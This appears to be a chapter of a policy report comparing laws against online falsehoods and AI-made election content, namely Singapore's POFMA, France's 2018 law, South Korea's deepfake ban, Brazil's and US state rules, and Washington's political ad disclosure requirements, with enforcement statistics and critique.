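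Few recipients have contested an order, and fewer have won. *Govt to continue studying if levers beyond Pofma are needed* (Goh, 2024) reports that ministers had received 14 requests to cancel an order by June 2024. They granted one, to the Australia-based East Asia Forum, after the disputed article's writer had apologised and had it taken down everywhere. Eight of the other 13 applicants went to court. The courts dismissed six appeals, one applicant withdrew, and the opposition Singapore Democratic Party (SDP) won in part, after which the government issued a new order. In the SDP's case, the Court of Appeal ruled in 2021 that whoever made the statement must prove it true. Ministers may have chosen their cases carefully, but that burden of proof would give the government a high success rate even if they had not.

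### What the orders covered and whom they hit

Goh counted 163 orders by June 2024, 65 of them in 2020. The POFMA Office's *POFMA Action Taken Up To 1 Jul 2026* (2026) gives totals for two more years.

| | June 2024 (Goh) | July 2026 (POFMA Office) |
|---|---|---|
| Correction directions to authors | 113 | 146 |
| Orders to platforms to notify a post's readers | 20 | 39 |
| Notices to the whole public | 5 | 5 |
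| Orders to internet providers to block a site | 3 | 5 |
| Declared online locations | 16 | 27 |
| Orders to delete or disable a single post | 0 | 0 |
| Orders to shut out fake accounts | 0 | 0 |

Ministers have consistently acted in about 13 or 14 cases a year. Orders to platforms have grown faster than orders to authors. Platforms usually receive orders after an author refuses to comply, so authors may be refusing more often, although one refusal can lead to several orders if the author posted on several platforms. Every platform that received an order up to June 2024 complied. Facebook, which was involved in 110 of the 163 orders, complied under protest, and in February 2020 it called an order to block an entire page disproportionate.

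The two rows of zeros matter most for comparing POFMA with other laws. The government has never ordered anyone to delete a post, so the overblocking found in systems that require deletion cannot arise in the same way. But it has blocked whole sites and pages, including any lawful material on them.

The order to shut out fake accounts is the act's tool against influence operations. It covers bots, accounts under false identities and coordinated groups that mislead users. No minister used it in almost seven years. Platforms may have removed such networks unprompted, or the authorities may have relied on the Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act, which Singapore passed in October 2021. We can learn almost nothing about covert networks from POFMA's record, because it consists of cases against statements.

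Of the 163 orders, 44 concerned Covid-19, 11 concerned a dispute over ministers' rented state bungalows in Ridout Road, and 10 concerned a claim about plans for a population of 10 million. Three recipients account for 60 of the orders, with 27 going to the blogger Alex Tan, 21 to the news site The Online Citizen and its successor, and 12 to Kenneth Jeyaretnam, head of the opposition Reform Party.

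Orders are harder to use against anonymous authors. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told Goh about messages during the pandemic that blamed particular ethnic groups for spreading the virus, and said the government had nobody to send an order to. The act allows a notice to the whole public in such cases, and ministers have used this power five times. But to notify only the readers of a particular message, the service must know who they are, and it is doubtful that encrypted chat services do.

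### Critics and prosecutions

Human rights organisations object most to the choice of targets under the act. Human Rights Watch's *Singapore* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and CIVICUS, argues that ministers have "overwhelmingly" used the act against human rights defenders and government critics, and that it lacks a public interest defence. The available counts cannot confirm or refute the claim about targets, because they sort orders by topic and not by the recipient's politics. The POFMA Office notes that 21 of 38 cases between 2020 and early 2023 concerned Covid-19, but an order about Covid-19 can still go to a government critic. Carol Soon, a Singaporean researcher who gave evidence to Parliament before it passed the act, told Goh that action generally fell on prominent political figures and activists, which she read as a sign that the government recognises their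 influence.

The law puts more pressure on speakers than the government's defence suggests. The government says that a correction leaves the original in place, so readers can compare the two and judge for themselves, and that the courts have the final say. Both points are true of the law as written. But the opposition politician Leong Mun Wai took down his post after receiving an order, and resigned as his party's secretary-general in February 2024 to "take responsibility". In 2021 the home affairs ministry first wrote to eight people and a Facebook page about posts misrepresenting the minister. Eight of the nine apologised or corrected their posts, and only the activist Jolovan Wham received a formal direction. Counts of orders therefore leave out some of the speech that the law changed. It is unclear whether academics also censor themselves. Alton Chua, a communication scholar, told Goh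 that he could not tell whether the government had spared academics or the law had made them careful.

Some disputes are about interpretation rather than fact. In June 2024 the SDP posted that the state had prosecuted three women for organising support for Palestinians, although the charges concerned a procession without a permit. The government ordered a correction, and in April 2025 the minister refused to change the order, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Shanmugam rejects SDP's appeal to change Pofma directive*. A reader could take the post as a false account of the charges or as an opinion about the motive behind them.

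The opposition Workers' Party, whose MPs voted against the act, wants courts to approve orders before they take effect. That would avoid the awkwardness of ministers judging criticism of the government, but it would probably slow the process.

Until 2026, Singapore enforced the act without criminal charges. In March, prosecutors charged the government critic Jay Ish'haq Rajoo with communicating false statements, along with defamation and promoting ill will between racial groups. He had received conditional warnings over videos from 2023 before he allegedly offended again in August 2025, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Man To Be Charged With Offences Under The Penal Code And POFMA* (2026).

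In October 2024 the activist Kokila Annamalai received a correction direction over posts about the execution of prisoners and did not comply. Six days later the government told Meta and X to alert users who had seen the posts, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Minister for Home Affairs Instructs POFMA Office to Issue Targeted Correction Direction* (2024). This meant the correction could reach her readers without her cooperation, but the state still charged her. The maximum penalty is a fine of S$20,000 and a year in prison. She contested the charge in October 2026, in what CNA's *Activist Kokila Annamalai contests charge of allegedly defying POFMA order* (2026) describes as the first such trial.

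### Publishers who carried on

The most persistent recipients kept publishing. When the government made The Online Citizen a declared location in July 2023, its team moved to a new outlet, Gutzy Asia. The declaration covered named pages, and the team kept its writers and, presumably, many of its readers. Tan received orders over five Facebook pages. Jeyaretnam obeyed every order, labelled his five platforms as declared locations and went on posting.

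The government responded by widening its measures. A second declaration took effect on 22 July 2025 and covers The Online Citizen's website and its Facebook, Instagram and X pages until July 2027. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore*, the declaration bars the operators from profiting and others from funding them, and requires advertising firms to take reasonable steps to keep paid content off the pages. The site kept publishing, and in March 2026 the government issued its 24th correction direction in six years against the site and its affiliated pages, this time ordering it to print the notice in The Straits Times.

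The Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2026) justified the print notice on the grounds that falsehoods also spread by word of mouth to people who never saw the original online. This is reasonable, but a newspaper notice also introduces the false claim to readers who had never heard it. Nobody appears to have measured whether the notice corrected more people than it exposed to the claim, or whether the declarations reduced the site's audience.

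### Whether corrections change beliefs

The main evidence for POFMA's effectiveness is a 2023 survey by the Centre of Excellence for National Security, part of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. *How Effective is POFMA in Battling Online Falsehoods?* (RSIS, 2024) summarises the 1,004 responses. Over half of the respondents agreed that the act was effective in preventing falsehoods from spreading, and slightly more than a third agreed that it was effective in stopping people from creating them. The survey also presented ten real cases, and in each of them more than 80 percent of respondents believed the government's clarification rather than the original post.

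The researchers conclude that the act is "fit for purpose", but their survey measured opinions about the law, not the spread of falsehoods. Respondents could hardly know how far a rumour would have travelled without an order. The 80 percent figure also lacks a baseline. If 75 percent would have disbelieved the post anyway, the clarification added little. Measuring its effect would require a comparison group who saw the posts without the clarification. Some respondents may also have hesitated to tell a survey that they disbelieved the government.

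An earlier survey was less favourable. Soon's study of the 2020 election found that 39 percent of about 2,000 people were confident that rules like POFMA had reduced false information online, while 41 percent neither agreed nor disagreed and 20 percent disagreed. The two surveys used different wording, so they don't show that opinion improved.

The closest experimental evidence comes from Britain. *Correcting campaign misinformation* (2024) tested a fact check on 1,841 people. The fact check addressed a claim from the 2017 election campaign that immigration from the EU hurt the National Health Service. A control group rated the claim again without seeing the fact check. The fact check corrected beliefs, but the effect had disappeared by the follow-up survey. It made little difference whether the correction came from an independent organisation, a left-wing newspaper or a right-wing one.

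A correction whose effect fades could still matter if it arrives just before people vote. But the experiment did not test a notice from a government the post had criticised, or one the author was forced to publish. People who distrust the government may well discount such a notice. Eugene Tan, a law professor, warned in Goh's article that readers may come to assume that a statement without a notice is probably true. With 146 correction directions issued in almost seven years, nearly every false statement online has no notice.

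### France's judge

France passed its law against the manipulation of information in December 2018. The law required platforms to keep a register of political ads and created an urgent procedure at a Paris court. A candidate, a party, the public prosecutor or anyone else with a legal interest can ask a judge to stop a false statement from spreading online. The text that the Assemblée nationale adopted gives the judge 48 hours to rule, and the appeal court another 48. The judge can order hosts and platforms to remove content or, failing that, order internet providers to act. The procedure is available from three months before the month of a presidential, parliamentary or European election or a referendum until the deciding vote.

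The conditions are strict. The statement must be inaccurate or misleading and capable of distorting the vote, and someone must be spreading it deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. In December 2018 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, narrowed the procedure further. According to the French government's *Étude d'impact* (2026), the Council decided that it must be possible to prove objectively that the statement is false, and that both its falsity and the risk to the vote must be obvious. Opinions, parodies, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations do not count.

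The first case came in May 2019, during the European election campaign, and concerned a tweet by the interior minister, Christophe Castaner. On 1 May he tweeted that people had attacked the Pitié-Salpêtrière hospital in Paris, assaulted its staff and injured a police officer. A member of the European Parliament and a left-wing senator thought this was false and summoned Twitter to court on 10 May (Blocman, *First urgent application to block dissemination of a tweet*, 2019). The judge examined every legal condition and rejected the request to block the tweet on 17 May, according to *Fake News* (2019), a note on the ruling by the French law firm Seban & Associés.

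The case fitted the law badly. Judges ask whether the information lacks any link to real facts, and demonstrators had entered the hospital's grounds that day, so the dispute was about how the minister had described a real event. He had also posted the tweet from his own account, which is hard to present as artificial or automated spreading. The procedure was not especially fast either. The ruling came a week after the summons and 16 days after the tweet, so the 48-hour limit evidently did not run from the summons.

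In July 2026 the government still cited this ruling to explain how judges apply the article. The same month the Sénat (2026) called for greater use of the procedure and at least five more staff for Arcom, the media regulator.

### Why ministers used their power and French applicants did not

The two laws differ at nearly every point that affects how easily someone can obtain an order.

| | Singapore | France |
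|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A minister | A judge |
| When | At any time | Around certain elections |
| Partly misleading statements | Covered | Excluded |
| How the statement spread | Irrelevant to a correction | Must be deliberate, massive, and artificial or automated |
| Who must prove the case | The author, on appeal | The applicant |
| Usual remedy | A notice beside the post | Removal or another measure that stops the spread |

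A Singaporean minister has staff to monitor posts and draft the correction, and bears little risk of losing. A French candidate has to find a lawyer in the last weeks of a campaign, and suing draws attention to the false claim. If the candidate loses, opponents could present the defeat as proof that the claim was true. The candidate must also show that the claim was spread artificially, although the platform holds most of the data on who runs the accounts. Two countries are too few to tell which of these differences matters most, and France may have had few disinformation campaigns that met the law's conditions.

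The French law's definition suits influence operations better than Singapore's because it describes how a covert network behaves. On that basis, Seban & Associés (2025) reads the law as aimed only at the gravest, coordinated interference. Singapore's correction power requires a false statement and a public interest in correcting it, but not covert or coordinated spreading. It can therefore be used against an honest citizen who gets a fact wrong, but not against a foreign agent who posts true stories under an invented name. The French drafters protected ordinary speech by requiring proof of manipulation, but this proof is the hardest thing to obtain before election day.

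The French government's *Projet de loi relatif à la lutte contre les ingérences étrangères* (2026), sent to the Senate in July 2026, would extend the French procedure to all elections, including municipal ones. It would also allow similar orders outside campaigns against false claims that gravely threaten national interests, such as a video that circulated in December 2025 and announced a coup in France. More courts could hear cases, and a decree would set the deadlines, replacing the 48 hours now in the statute. But applicants would still have to prove that the claim was spread deliberately, massively and artificially, which is probably the condition that deters them most.

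The government plans to judge the change to the election procedure by the number of applications and removal orders. Its stated goal is more court-ordered removals, so an election without any false campaigns would look like a failure.

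## Bans on AI-made election content: South Korea, Brazil and the American states

Singapore's ministers and the French judge had to decide whether a statement was false. A ban on AI-made election content mostly avoids that question, which in principle makes it suitable for a short campaign. The authorities need to show that somebody used AI to make realistic material for or against a candidate in a set period before a vote. These bans are also the closest precedent for rules on AI-generated influence operations. South Korea has the fullest record, with figures from three nationwide elections.

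### From campaign novelty to ban

At first, Korean politicians treated synthetic video as a campaign tool. In the 2022 presidential election, the People Power Party published videos in which an AI avatar of its candidate, Yoon Suk Yeol, gave cheeky answers to voters' questions. The videos were popular with people in their 20s and 30s. A few months later, some of the party's candidates in the local elections used videos in which an avatar of Yoon, by then president, appeared to endorse them. The National Election Commission could do little because the law set no penalty.

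Korea JoongAng Daily's *Deepfakes, real votes* (2026) describes how parliament then arrived at a ban. In November 2023, members of a special committee leaned towards allowing AI-made material with a clear label, and some hoped it would make campaigns cheaper. Jang Dong-hyeok of the People Power Party objected that fake videos were hard to define in law and easy to abuse, and the committee moved to a complete ban for the 90 days before a vote. The difficulty of definition is a strange reason for a ban, which needs a definition as much as a labelling rule does. The committee had looked at a Californian law with a 60-day period, but the 90 days match an existing Korean rule that stops legislators from publishing reports on their own work before a general election.

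Campaigners may use realistic AI-made material outside the 90 days before an election if they label it. For the local elections of 3 June 2026, the ban began on 5 March.

### Finding the posts

Commission staff look for suspicious posts and ask platforms to delete them. Since December 2025, a team of 440 has focused on false information and defamation. The team uses a detection program called Aegis because staff can no longer tell many AI-made videos from real footage by eye. Staff also struggle to find what people share in closed group chats on KakaoTalk, the country's main messenger.

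On 11 April 2025, before the presidential election, the commission's officials met portals, online communities and chatbot firms, including Naver and Kakao, to explain the rules and ask for quick deletions. The industry body that organised the meeting promised to cooperate, according to Asia Economy's *Fake Videos Created with 'Deepfake' Related to Presidential Election Prohibited*. All the companies named as attending were Korean.

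The number of deletion requests rose sharply after the first election under the ban:

| Election | Requests to delete deepfakes |
|---|---|
| Parliament, April 2024 | 388 |
| President, June 2025 | 10,510 |
| Local governments, June 2026 | 10,319 by 27 May, a week before the vote |

The 2026 count comes from Asia Economy's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake Posts' Violations*. A week earlier it was 8,832, so the commission was adding about 210 requests a day. Extrapolating that pace to election day gives a total close to 11,800.

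Newspapers describe these numbers differently. *Over 10,000 'AI·deepfake illegal election materials' proliferated during the presidential election* (Ahn, 2026) describes the first two as counts of illegal materials that the authorities detected. DigitalToday describes the third as a count of requests to delete posts suspected of breaking the rules, which is more accurate because courts had ruled on almost none of the posts.

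A 27-fold increase in fourteen months is too large to come only from better searching, and image and video generators became much cheaper and more convincing in that time. But the figures cannot show how much each cause contributed. The ban had been in force for less than three months before the 2024 election, so the commission was still learning to enforce it. A presidential race also attracts more attention than parliamentary contests in separate districts. The similar counts for 2025 and 2026 are just as hard to interpret. Local elections usually attract less interest, so the 2026 count could mean that deepfakes had become more common or that the larger team was catching more of them.

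### A detector that is right 92 percent of the time

In March 2026 the interior ministry announced that it would use a new detection model, developed with the National Forensic Service, in the local elections. The model examines the whole video and also looks for traces of manipulation in particular areas, such as the face. Ahn reports that it was about 92 percent accurate in testing.

How useful that is depends on what share of the posts the model checks are fake. Suppose it correctly classifies 92 percent of deepfakes and 92 percent of genuine posts, and it checks a million posts, 1,000 of them deepfakes.

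| | Flagged as fake | Passed as genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfakes | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
| Genuine posts | 79,920 | 919,080 | 999,000 |
| Total | 80,840 | 919,160 | 1,000,000 |

Only 920 of the 80,840 flagged posts are deepfakes, or about 1 in 88. The model wrongly flags just 8 percent of genuine posts, but there are 999 genuine posts for every fake one, so the false alarms far outnumber the deepfakes it catches. If the commission asked platforms to delete everything the model flagged, nearly 99 percent of the deletions would be mistakes. If the 440 staff checked each flagged post by hand instead, each would have about 184 to judge.

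The same model is much more useful on posts that someone has already picked out as suspicious. If 1,000 of 10,000 such posts were deepfakes, it would correctly flag 920 of them and wrongly flag 720 other posts, so more than half of the flagged posts would be deepfakes. The officials' remarks suggest that they mainly use detection this way, to check videos that staff cannot judge by eye. This keeps the errors manageable, but staff or members of the public must first notice the video.

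The example assumes that the detector is equally accurate on real and fake posts, which the ministry's single figure does not establish. A detector can also score 92 percent on the generators in its test set and do worse on one released a month later. Even a perfect detector could establish only that software made a video, and the ban also requires that the video is hard to distinguish from reality and that its maker was campaigning.

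### Few people punished

The commission filed its first criminal complaint under the ban on 29 May 2025, five days before the presidential election. According to Asia Economy's *Election Commission Files First Complaint Over Deepfake Electioneering*, the commission accused three YouTube channel operators of posting images of the candidates Lee Jae-myung and Kim Moon-soo in prison uniforms, 35 times in all, and of posting ten videos in which AI-generated announcers presented partisan material as news. The minimum penalty is a fine of 10 million won.

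Officials used the labelling rule before they began enforcing the 2026 ban. In December 2025 a local branch of the commission in North Gyeongsang Province fined two people 5 million won each (about $3,400) for AI-made videos without the required disclosure, according to MLex's *First enforcement of election law on AI deepfakes reported in South Korea* (2025). In February 2026 the commission reported Park Seong-jin, who was seeking to become mayor of an Ulsan district, to police for posting a fake news broadcast in which *TIME* magazine named him the person to lead the district. He withdrew two weeks later. Korea JoongAng Daily calls the report on Park the first complaint to police under the deepfake provisions, but the complaint against the YouTubers came eight months earlier.

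By 20 May 2026 the commission had filed two criminal complaints, requested one investigation and issued 32 warnings in connection with the local elections. It had taken about one action against a person for every 250 deletion requests.

The police totals are higher because police also pursue cases that the commission did not bring. On election day they had 51 suspects in 32 deepfake cases, according to Asia Economy's *From Deepfakes to Assault*. Sixteen of the cases involved video, 15 images and one a voice. The police published final numbers on 3 December 2026, when Korea's six-month time limit for most election offences ran out, as 최 (2026) reports in *경찰, 선거범죄 첫 전담에 8192명 수사…직전대비 101% 증가*.

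| | Presidential election 2025 | Local elections 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated for deepfake electioneering | 26 | 87 |
| Of these, sent to prosecutors | 3 | 26 |

Enforcement has become more serious. Police referred 30 percent of deepfake suspects to prosecutors in 2026, up from about one in nine in 2025 and close to the 32 percent for election suspects in general. A referral does not necessarily lead to a conviction. Deepfake suspects were only 1 percent of the 8,192 people police investigated over the 2026 elections, and none of the 31 people police detained appears in the statistics under deepfake electioneering.

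Comparing 26 referrals with more than 10,000 deletion requests somewhat overstates how rarely people were referred, because one person can make many posts. The three YouTubers alone made at least 45. But most people who posted a deepfake probably faced nothing worse than its deletion.

The people in these cases were domestic and fairly easy to find. They ran YouTube channels, sought local office or, in one pending case, allegedly worked for a campaign. The OECD incident database entry *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026) describes accusations that a campaign for governor of South Gyeongsang made deepfakes to defame an opponent, with public officials suspected of involvement. Asia Economy's *Police Investigate 304 Local Election Offenses* reports that eight of the 304 election cases under investigation in Seoul on 1 June concerned AI.

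Foreign operators are harder to prosecute. In February 2026 the acting prosecutor general, Koo Ja-hyun, promised to use forensic tools to find offenders "including people who use overseas servers", and the head of the police said officers would trace the original creators and the first people to spread their work (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Authorities vow 'strict punishment' for the creation, spread of AI deepfake videos*). Police may still catch someone in Korea who uses a foreign server, but identifying an author who lives abroad doesn't bring them before a Korean court. The published totals don't separate domestic from foreign suspects, so it's unclear from them whether police found any foreign operation.

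Even inside the country, an image can influence voters before anyone establishes who made it. In May 2026 thousands of people saw an AI-generated picture of a man who looked like Cho Kuk, a party leader running for parliament, carrying shopping bags through a market. Cho's campaign denied any involvement, and the picture was flattering, so its creator could have been a supporter, a careless member of staff or somebody hoping to embarrass him.

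### Slower abroad than at home

If punishment is rare, the ban depends mostly on platforms deleting posts quickly. The commission gave the legislator Jung Heeyong data on how well this works for all kinds of illegal election posts. Asia Economy's *Around 10,000 Illegal Online Election Posts Left in Plain Sight* reports 251,379 such posts across the two elections of 2022 and those of 2024 and 2025. About 70 percent broke the rules on publishing opinion polls. Deepfakes made up 10,898, or 4 percent, which is the sum of the 388 and 10,510 requests from the last two elections.

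Of all these posts, 11,105 were still online, some after nearly four years. The newspaper gives the share left undeleted on three foreign services, but these percentages do not match the counts printed beside them. Dividing the posts still online by the posts found gives higher rates:

| | Illegal posts found | Still online | Published rate | Recomputed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | 79,671 | 8,338 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
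| X | 11,615 | 1,374 | 10.3% | 11.8% |
| YouTube | 2,503 | 202 | 7% | 8.1% |
| All other sites | 157,590 | 1,191 | not given | 0.8% |
| Total | 251,379 | 11,105 | not given | 4.4% |

The row for all other sites is the total minus the three services. It consists almost entirely of Korean news sites and portals, plus TikTok. The published counts by platform also add up to 70 more than the published total. Neither error changes the order of the platforms, but both are reasons not to quote the figures to a decimal place.

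Domestic platforms took an average of 3.5 days to delete posts, and foreign ones took 13.6. At those rates, a Korean portal would act on a request sent on 27 May 2026 around 30 May, and a foreign platform would act around 9 June, six days after the vote. The commission made roughly 1,500 of its deepfake requests in the week ending 27 May. Any that foreign platforms handled at their usual speed achieved little before people voted.

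Part of the difference probably comes from who published the material, not where the company is based. A newspaper that published a poll improperly has an editor the commission can telephone and a good reason to correct the page, while an anonymous Facebook account has neither. The data don't include separate deletion times for deepfakes, which platforms might treat as more urgent. An average also doesn't show whether a few posts stayed up for months. Jung published the numbers to argue for tighter control of foreign platforms.

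Other Korean figures from the same autumn, though not about elections, support the general picture. According to 서 (2026), in *X 마약·성매매 게시물 방치*, a regulator told parliament in October 2026 that foreign platforms complied with about 90 percent of its requests to correct or remove content, and that X accounted for most of the refusals. The roughly 10 percent of requests they did not meet is close to the share of election posts still up on Facebook, Instagram and X.

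The authorities get even less cooperation when they ask for information. A revised law on online services required nine large platforms to hand over their policies on false content. Two months after it took effect, only one, the Korean forum DC Inside, had done so. Kim Jong-cheol, head of the broadcasting and media regulator, told parliament that he had no adequate way to compel the others (서 (2026), in *과방위, 플랫폼·티빙·AI 현안 점검*). Edaily's *구글·유튜브·인스타, 허위정보 얼마나 지웠나…정부도 모른다* (2026) reports that by 11 October five domestic platforms had supplied data and four foreign companies had not replied. The government therefore does not know how much false content Google, Instagram, X or TikTok removes in South Korea.

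### Satire, fans and lawful posts

The commission interprets the ban broadly. The law covers AI-made sound, images and video that are "difficult to distinguish from reality", and at the April 2025 meeting an official said that even a slight possibility of voters taking the material for real was enough. Because somebody will misunderstand almost any picture, this reading leaves only a small exemption for obviously artificial content.

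The case against the three YouTubers shows the difficulty, because the complaint treated two different kinds of video as violations of the same provision. Some videos showed the candidates in prison, which few voters can have believed, since both candidates were appearing in public every day. Cartoonists have long drawn politicians in prison clothes, and one could have published the same scene in ink without breaking this rule. Viewers might well mistake the other videos, which had invented newsreaders, for journalism.

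Much of the other material is supportive. Commission officials told Korea JoongAng Daily that they often get complaints from people who posted only as fans and see no reason for the authorities to step in. Some politicians add that no authority can realistically police what supporters create on their own, and that AI makes campaigning much cheaper. The saving matters most to candidates with little money. The ban covers truthful material and people who have agreed to appear, so a candidate who cannot afford a film crew may not use an AI version of herself to explain her own programme in the last three months before an election.

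The commission sometimes mistakes lawful posts for illegal ones. On 13 April 2020, two days before a parliamentary election, its Daejeon branch asked the operator of an online community for women to delete three coarse posts under a rule against insulting a region or a sex while campaigning. One urged readers to vote against left-wing parties, another attacked a journalist for singling out two female candidates with criminal records, and the third raged at an unidentified man who had thrown a stone at a party worker. In *정보 삭제 요청 처분 취소* (2025), the Supreme Court of Korea held that none had broken the rule, because the insults had no direct connection with a party or candidate, and sent the case back to the lower court.

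That judgment came on 11 December 2025, five years and eight months after the request. The case did not involve AI, but deletion requests for deepfakes work in much the same way, so a citizen whose parody is deleted a week before the vote cannot expect a faster remedy. One case cannot show how common such errors are. That would require a legal review of deleted posts like the one in Germany, France and Sweden.

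### Brazil puts the candidate at risk

Brazil's ban comes from the Superior Electoral Court, which organises elections and rules on disputes about them. Its Resolution 23,732, adopted in February 2024, prohibits synthetic audio or video that creates or alters the image or voice of a person, living, dead or fictitious, to harm or favour a candidacy, even with that person's permission. Campaigns may use AI for other purposes if they label the result. The court also made platforms jointly liable if they do not immediately remove certain kinds of content during the election period, including AI-made material that breaks the labelling rules.

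Brazil differs from South Korea mainly in its penalty. A candidate who uses a deepfake can lose their registration or, after winning, their office. This gives campaigns a far stronger reason to comply than a fine, which a wealthy candidate could treat as an expense. The penalty can't be applied to someone who isn't running, and a court must still connect the video with the candidate. If benefiting from a deepfake were enough for disqualification, an opponent could make a flattering one and report it. Cho Kuk's shopping picture illustrates this risk.

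The rule first applied in the municipal elections of October 2024, and the general election of October 2026 was the first presidential vote under it. The Supreme Court had suspended X in Brazil for most of the 2024 campaign, which makes that campaign a poor test of the rule. Any fall in deepfakes that year could have come from the ban or from the absence of a major platform.

### Singapore's ban on fake candidates

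Singapore passed a narrower ban in October 2024, five years after POFMA. It applies only for the few weeks from the formal calling of an election until the polls close, and only to online election advertising that shows a candidate saying or doing something they did not say or do. It covers fakes made with conventional editing as well as AI. The material must be realistic enough that some members of the public would reasonably believe it, so cartoons and obvious memes are still allowed. As in South Korea, the ban applies whether the fake helps or harms the candidate.

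Singapore's lawmakers dealt with the difficulty of proving a video false by relying on the candidate's own knowledge. A candidate who appears in a suspicious video can ask the returning officer, who runs the election, to act, and must declare that the video is false. Lying in the declaration is an offence, and a winner who does so can lose the seat. Officials can order the poster or the platform to take the video down. A social media company that refuses risks a fine of up to S$1 million, and anyone else risks a fine of up to S$1,000, a year in prison or both.

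This is a sensible way to avoid the detector's false alarms, because someone who knows what the candidate said checks each video. It works less well for fakes in which no candidate appears, such as a video of a riot, a bank run or a polling station on fire.

Singapore's ban on election deepfakes first applied in the general election of May 2025. In the most prominent online order of that campaign, the authorities told Meta to block ordinary Facebook posts by foreigners, including two Malaysian politicians writing under their own names. Deepfake rules cannot cover that kind of interference, so the order relied on a separate rule that bars foreigners from publishing online election advertising.

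### American laws and the First Amendment

In 2019 Texas made it a crime to publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election to harm a candidate or influence the result. By 2025 roughly half of the American states had a law on political deepfakes. Most of these states allow deepfakes that carry a disclaimer, while Texas and Minnesota chose criminal bans.

California tried to go further with two laws that the governor signed in September 2024, a few weeks after Elon Musk shared a parody advertisement in which an AI-generated imitation of Kamala Harris's voice mocked her candidacy. One law, AB 2839, prohibited knowingly distributing "materially deceptive" election content, generally for 120 days before a vote, and let people who received it sue. It allowed parody only if labeled. The other, AB 2655, required large platforms to block or label such content.

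The maker of the Harris video, Christopher Kohls, sued at once. In October 2024 the federal judge John Mendez suspended nearly all of AB 2839, calling it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". In August 2025 he struck down both laws. He ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment, which protects even false political speech in most circumstances, and that AB 2655 conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

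California required the label's text to be as large as the largest text elsewhere in the video. Kohls showed that on his clip the label would fill the screen and leave no room for the joke, so a rule its drafters saw as mild disclosure amounted to a ban for him. In his first ruling, Mendez did not object to a spoken disclosure for audio-only material, which suggests that a label's size and form can decide whether the requirement survives in court.

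Minnesota's law fared better at first. In January 2025 a federal judge refused to suspend it in another case that Kohls brought, and X filed its own challenge that April. A law can stay in force for years during litigation, but officials have little incentive to bring a prosecution that might lead to a ruling against it.

Known prosecutions under the state deepfake laws are very rare, and the best-documented American case relied on older rules. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls in which a copy of Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. Investigators traced the calls to Steve Kramer, a political consultant, who admitted commissioning them and said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million for falsifying the caller's number, and the telephone company Lingo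 Telecom settled for $1 million.

The state charged Kramer with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. His lawyers argued that the primary was only a straw poll because the national Democratic Party had not recognised it, and in June 2025 a jury acquitted him on every count. The prosecution had strong evidence, since the voice was fake, the message told people not to vote, and Kramer had admitted he was behind it. Regulators had more success with rules about telephone numbers, which did not require them to judge what the voice said.

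### Why nobody has isolated the effect of a ban

Measuring the effect of these laws requires an estimate of how many deepfakes voters would have seen without them. South Korea has no figures from earlier elections to compare with, because its election commission began counting violations only when the ban took effect. The numbers of removal requests in 2024, 2025 and 2026 also depend on how hard officials searched.

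Comparing countries is no easier. The security company Surfshark counts reported election deepfakes worldwide, and 김 (2026), in *전 세계 선거 딥페이크 27% 증가…한국, 누적 사례 세계 3위*, notes that its count for the first nine months of 2026 was 27 percent higher than for all of 2025. South Korea ranks third in the company's total since 2020. This ranking doesn't show that the ban failed, because a country with 440 officials searching for deepfakes will report more of them than one with none. The quality of the generators also changed everywhere during this period, and differences in election calendars affect the annual numbers.

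The American states look more promising, because they legislated in different years and neighbouring states without a law can serve as a comparison group. But a video about a presidential candidate circulates in all 50 states, whatever the law in one of them. Audiences for state and local races are more local, though there may be too few known deepfakes in those races to detect a difference. Court rulings in the middle of campaigns also changed which laws were in force.

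Choi's *지방선거의 쟁점구조와 2026년 지방선거의 개선 시나리오 분석* used 20,000 news articles and 136 academic abstracts to build a model of Korean local elections. In its simulations, measures against false information, along with more transparent candidate selection, improved political culture the most. This result follows from the links the model assumes between its variables, rather than from observing voters with and without the measures, so it doesn't show whether the measures work in practice.

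The start of the Korean ban, 90 days before an election, offers a better opportunity. Researchers could take random samples of political posts from the weeks before and after that date, and compare realistic AI-made posts with obvious cartoons, which stay lawful. If realistic posts fell relative to cartoons just after the ban began, the ban would be a plausible cause. Some campaigners would surely switch from realistic video to cartoons, which would overstate the effect, and people who knew the date might post early. The study would also need samples from Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, whose owners have not given the Korean government even their removal figures.

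## Political ad disclosure laws and the platforms that stopped selling ads

The judge who struck down California's deepfake rules objected to the state controlling what people could say about candidates. Disclosure laws mostly avoid that objection, because they don't restrict what an ad says. But many of them put the duty on the company selling the ad space, which can escape it by refusing to sell. Since 2018, Google, Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft have each refused political ads in at least one place after its government regulated such ads.

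### What a platform has to record

Washington State has one of the oldest and strictest of these laws. Since 1972 it has required anyone who sells political advertising to open their books to the public, and in 2018 the state spelled out what this means for digital platforms. The state Supreme Court's opinions, attached to Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026), describe the current rule. For each political ad, a platform must keep:

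- a copy of the ad and the name of the candidate or ballot measure it concerns
- the sponsor's name and address
- the cost, and when and how the sponsor paid
- the age, gender, location and other known traits of the people the ad targeted and reached, and how many times it appeared
- any AI tool the platform itself supplied to make synthetic media for the ad

The platform has to update this record within 24 hours of a change, keep it for five years and send it within two business days to anyone who asks. The penalty is up to $10,000 per violation, which a court can triple if the violation was intentional.

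A local newspaper can easily keep a record of its political ads, because someone on staff sees each ad, sends the invoice and files both. Online ads usually reach the page without anyone at the publisher seeing them. Google's representatives explained the process in the Canadian House of Commons' *ETHI Committee Meeting* (2019). While a page loads, the site signals that a user with certain characteristics is available. Advertisers bid for that user, and the winner's server puts the ad in the user's browser, all within a fraction of a second. The publisher doesn't immediately know which ad appeared. To give each publisher a record, Google would have to recognise the ad as political, tell the publisher it had run, and deliver a copy with the sponsor's details.

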